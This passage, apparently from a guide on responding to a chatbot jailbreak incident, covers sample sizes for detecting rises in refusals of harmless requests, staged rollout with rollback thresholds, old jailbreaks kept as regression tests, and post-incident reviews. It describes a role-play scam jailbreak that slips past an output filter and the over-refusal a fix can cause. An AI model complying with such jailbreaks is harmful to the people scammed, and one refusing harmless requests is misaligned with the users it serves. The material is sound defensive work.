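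Testing many harmless requests is usually better than repeating a few. When Jordan sent refused harmless prompts four more times, only 2% to 15% of them, depending on the model, got a mix of refusals and answers. A looser count raised that share to between a fifth and a third, but most refusals were still stable.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

Suppose the chatbot refuses 2% of harmless requests, and the team wants to know if the fix has raised that to 2.5%. It gives the fix to one group of users and compares them with another group. *Statistical primer*, a medical tutorial, gives a standard formula for the number of observations needed in each group:

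n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.02, p₂ is 0.025 and p̄ is their average, 0.0225. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that a fix with no effect would trigger a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the team would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. Both square roots come to about 0.2097, so the calculation is:

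n = (1.96 × 0.2097 + 0.842 × 0.2097)² / 0.005² ≈ 13,800

The team therefore needs about 14,000 conversations with harmless requests in each group. With only 2,000 in each, it would detect the rise about 19% of the time, so finding "no significant difference" would be weak evidence against a rise. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.25% takes about 52,000 conversations in each group, while detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,100.

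The formula assumes that the conversations are independent, but one security engineer may account for dozens of refusals. The team should therefore assign users to groups at random, count at most one conversation from each user, or collect more data. Reading all 28,000 conversations is impractical, so an automated judge has to count the refusals, and people should read a random sample from each group to check the judge's counts.

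### A small release and a condition for rollback

If the fix passes, the team can release it to 1% of users. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations a day, those users would have 14,000 conversations in about three and a half hours. Running the test for a full day is better because people use chatbots differently at night and at work.

As with a new system prompt, this stage can reveal over-refusal but very little about the jailbreak. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models live traffic as a stream in which each prompt has some chance of being harmful, and each harmful prompt has some chance of succeeding. If one conversation in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt and 1% of attempts still work, one conversation in a million is a successful jailbreak. A day at 1% of traffic would have only a 10% chance of containing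 even one, while after full release the team should expect about ten a day. The watch period for the jailbreak should therefore start when everyone has the fix and last at least a week, with another round of new variants tested a month later. Microsoft likewise advises close monitoring after each stage of a repair.

The team should write down the condition for rollback before the release, when nobody yet has a result to defend. For example:

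- Compare refusals of harmless requests after 14,000 conversations in each group. Roll back if the new version's rate is at least 0.35 percentage points higher.
- Roll back at once if a person confirms a new kind of serious failure, whatever the averages say.
- The person in command can order the rollback alone.

The threshold is 0.35 points because that is the smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level in groups of this size. With a threshold of 0.5, the team would miss a true rise of 0.5 about half the time, because chance would put the measured difference below the threshold. The team should also stick to the planned comparison. If it tests ten separate batches and reacts to any significant result, a harmless fix has a 40% chance of causing at least one false alarm.

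Rolling back a fix lets the jailbreak work again, so the rollback plan has to include a replacement, such as using the emergency block list or disabling a feature. For a very dangerous jailbreak, the team may decide in advance to keep the fix and accept many more refusals while it prepares a better one.

Teams shouldn't dismiss people who notice something wrong just because the average results are good, as OpenAI's misleading A/B test of GPT-4o showed. A few staff should read conversations from the new version every day of the watch period.

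### Old jailbreaks as permanent tests

After an incident, the team should keep the jailbreak, several variants and the harmless requests that resemble it. Software can then run them before the team releases any change to the model, system prompt or filters. Programmers call this a regression test, because it catches old faults that return. In July 2025, xAI accidentally restored old instructions, and a regression test might catch that kind of change.

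If the old jailbreaks used in a test are also in the filter's training data, the filter may pass by recognising their wording and still miss the same technique when it is worded differently. Attackers also switch techniques, and five rounds of training on other threats taught Sangfor's filter little about a new one.

An old jailbreak may also fail for reasons unrelated to the fix. Many depend on exact wording that suited an earlier model, so a new model can pass the test without being any harder to attack. The team can check this by running the same inputs on the new model without the filter or the added rule. If the jailbreaks still fail, the test doesn't show whether the fix works.

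A jailbreak that no longer works on the undefended model is still worth running occasionally, since a later model may be vulnerable again. But the team should add new variants every few months and keep some of them out of training. It should also report each technique's success rate separately, because the average would be only 5% if one technique worked every time and 19 others never did.

### The review after the incident

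A useful review lets someone who was not there understand what happened and repeat the tests. Nguyen and colleagues published a list of records for researchers to keep, which also suits a chatbot team. It includes the definition of success, the exact versions and settings, every prompt and reply in order, failed attempts, and the judge's instructions and scores. The team has to save these during the incident. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments for a case study because the existing logs were not detailed enough for a new analysis.

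The review also needs the decisions and their reasons. These invented entries concern the scam jailbreak.

| Question | Entry that helps little | Entry that helps |
|---|---|---|
| How did the team find out? | "From social media" | "From a customer's post, 19 hours after the first success in the logs. The detector had scored the exchange just below its threshold." |
| What failed? | "The model was vulnerable" | "The model complied, and the output filter had no role-play examples in its training data." |
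| Did the fix work? | "Yes, we tested it" | "No successes in 300 tries of the original. Two of 100 new variants still work. A person read every reply the judge flagged." |
| What did it cost users? | "A few more refusals" | "Refusals of harmless requests went from 2.0% to 2.2%, which could be chance. Bank staff complained most." |
| What happens next? | "Improve monitoring" | "Priya will lower the detector's threshold by 1 April, and Tom will check the extra false alarms a week later." |

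The review should include failed fixes, dismissed warnings and wrong guesses. Staff will leave these out if they expect punishment, so reviewers should ask why a decision looked sensible at the time. They should give each follow-up task an owner and a date.
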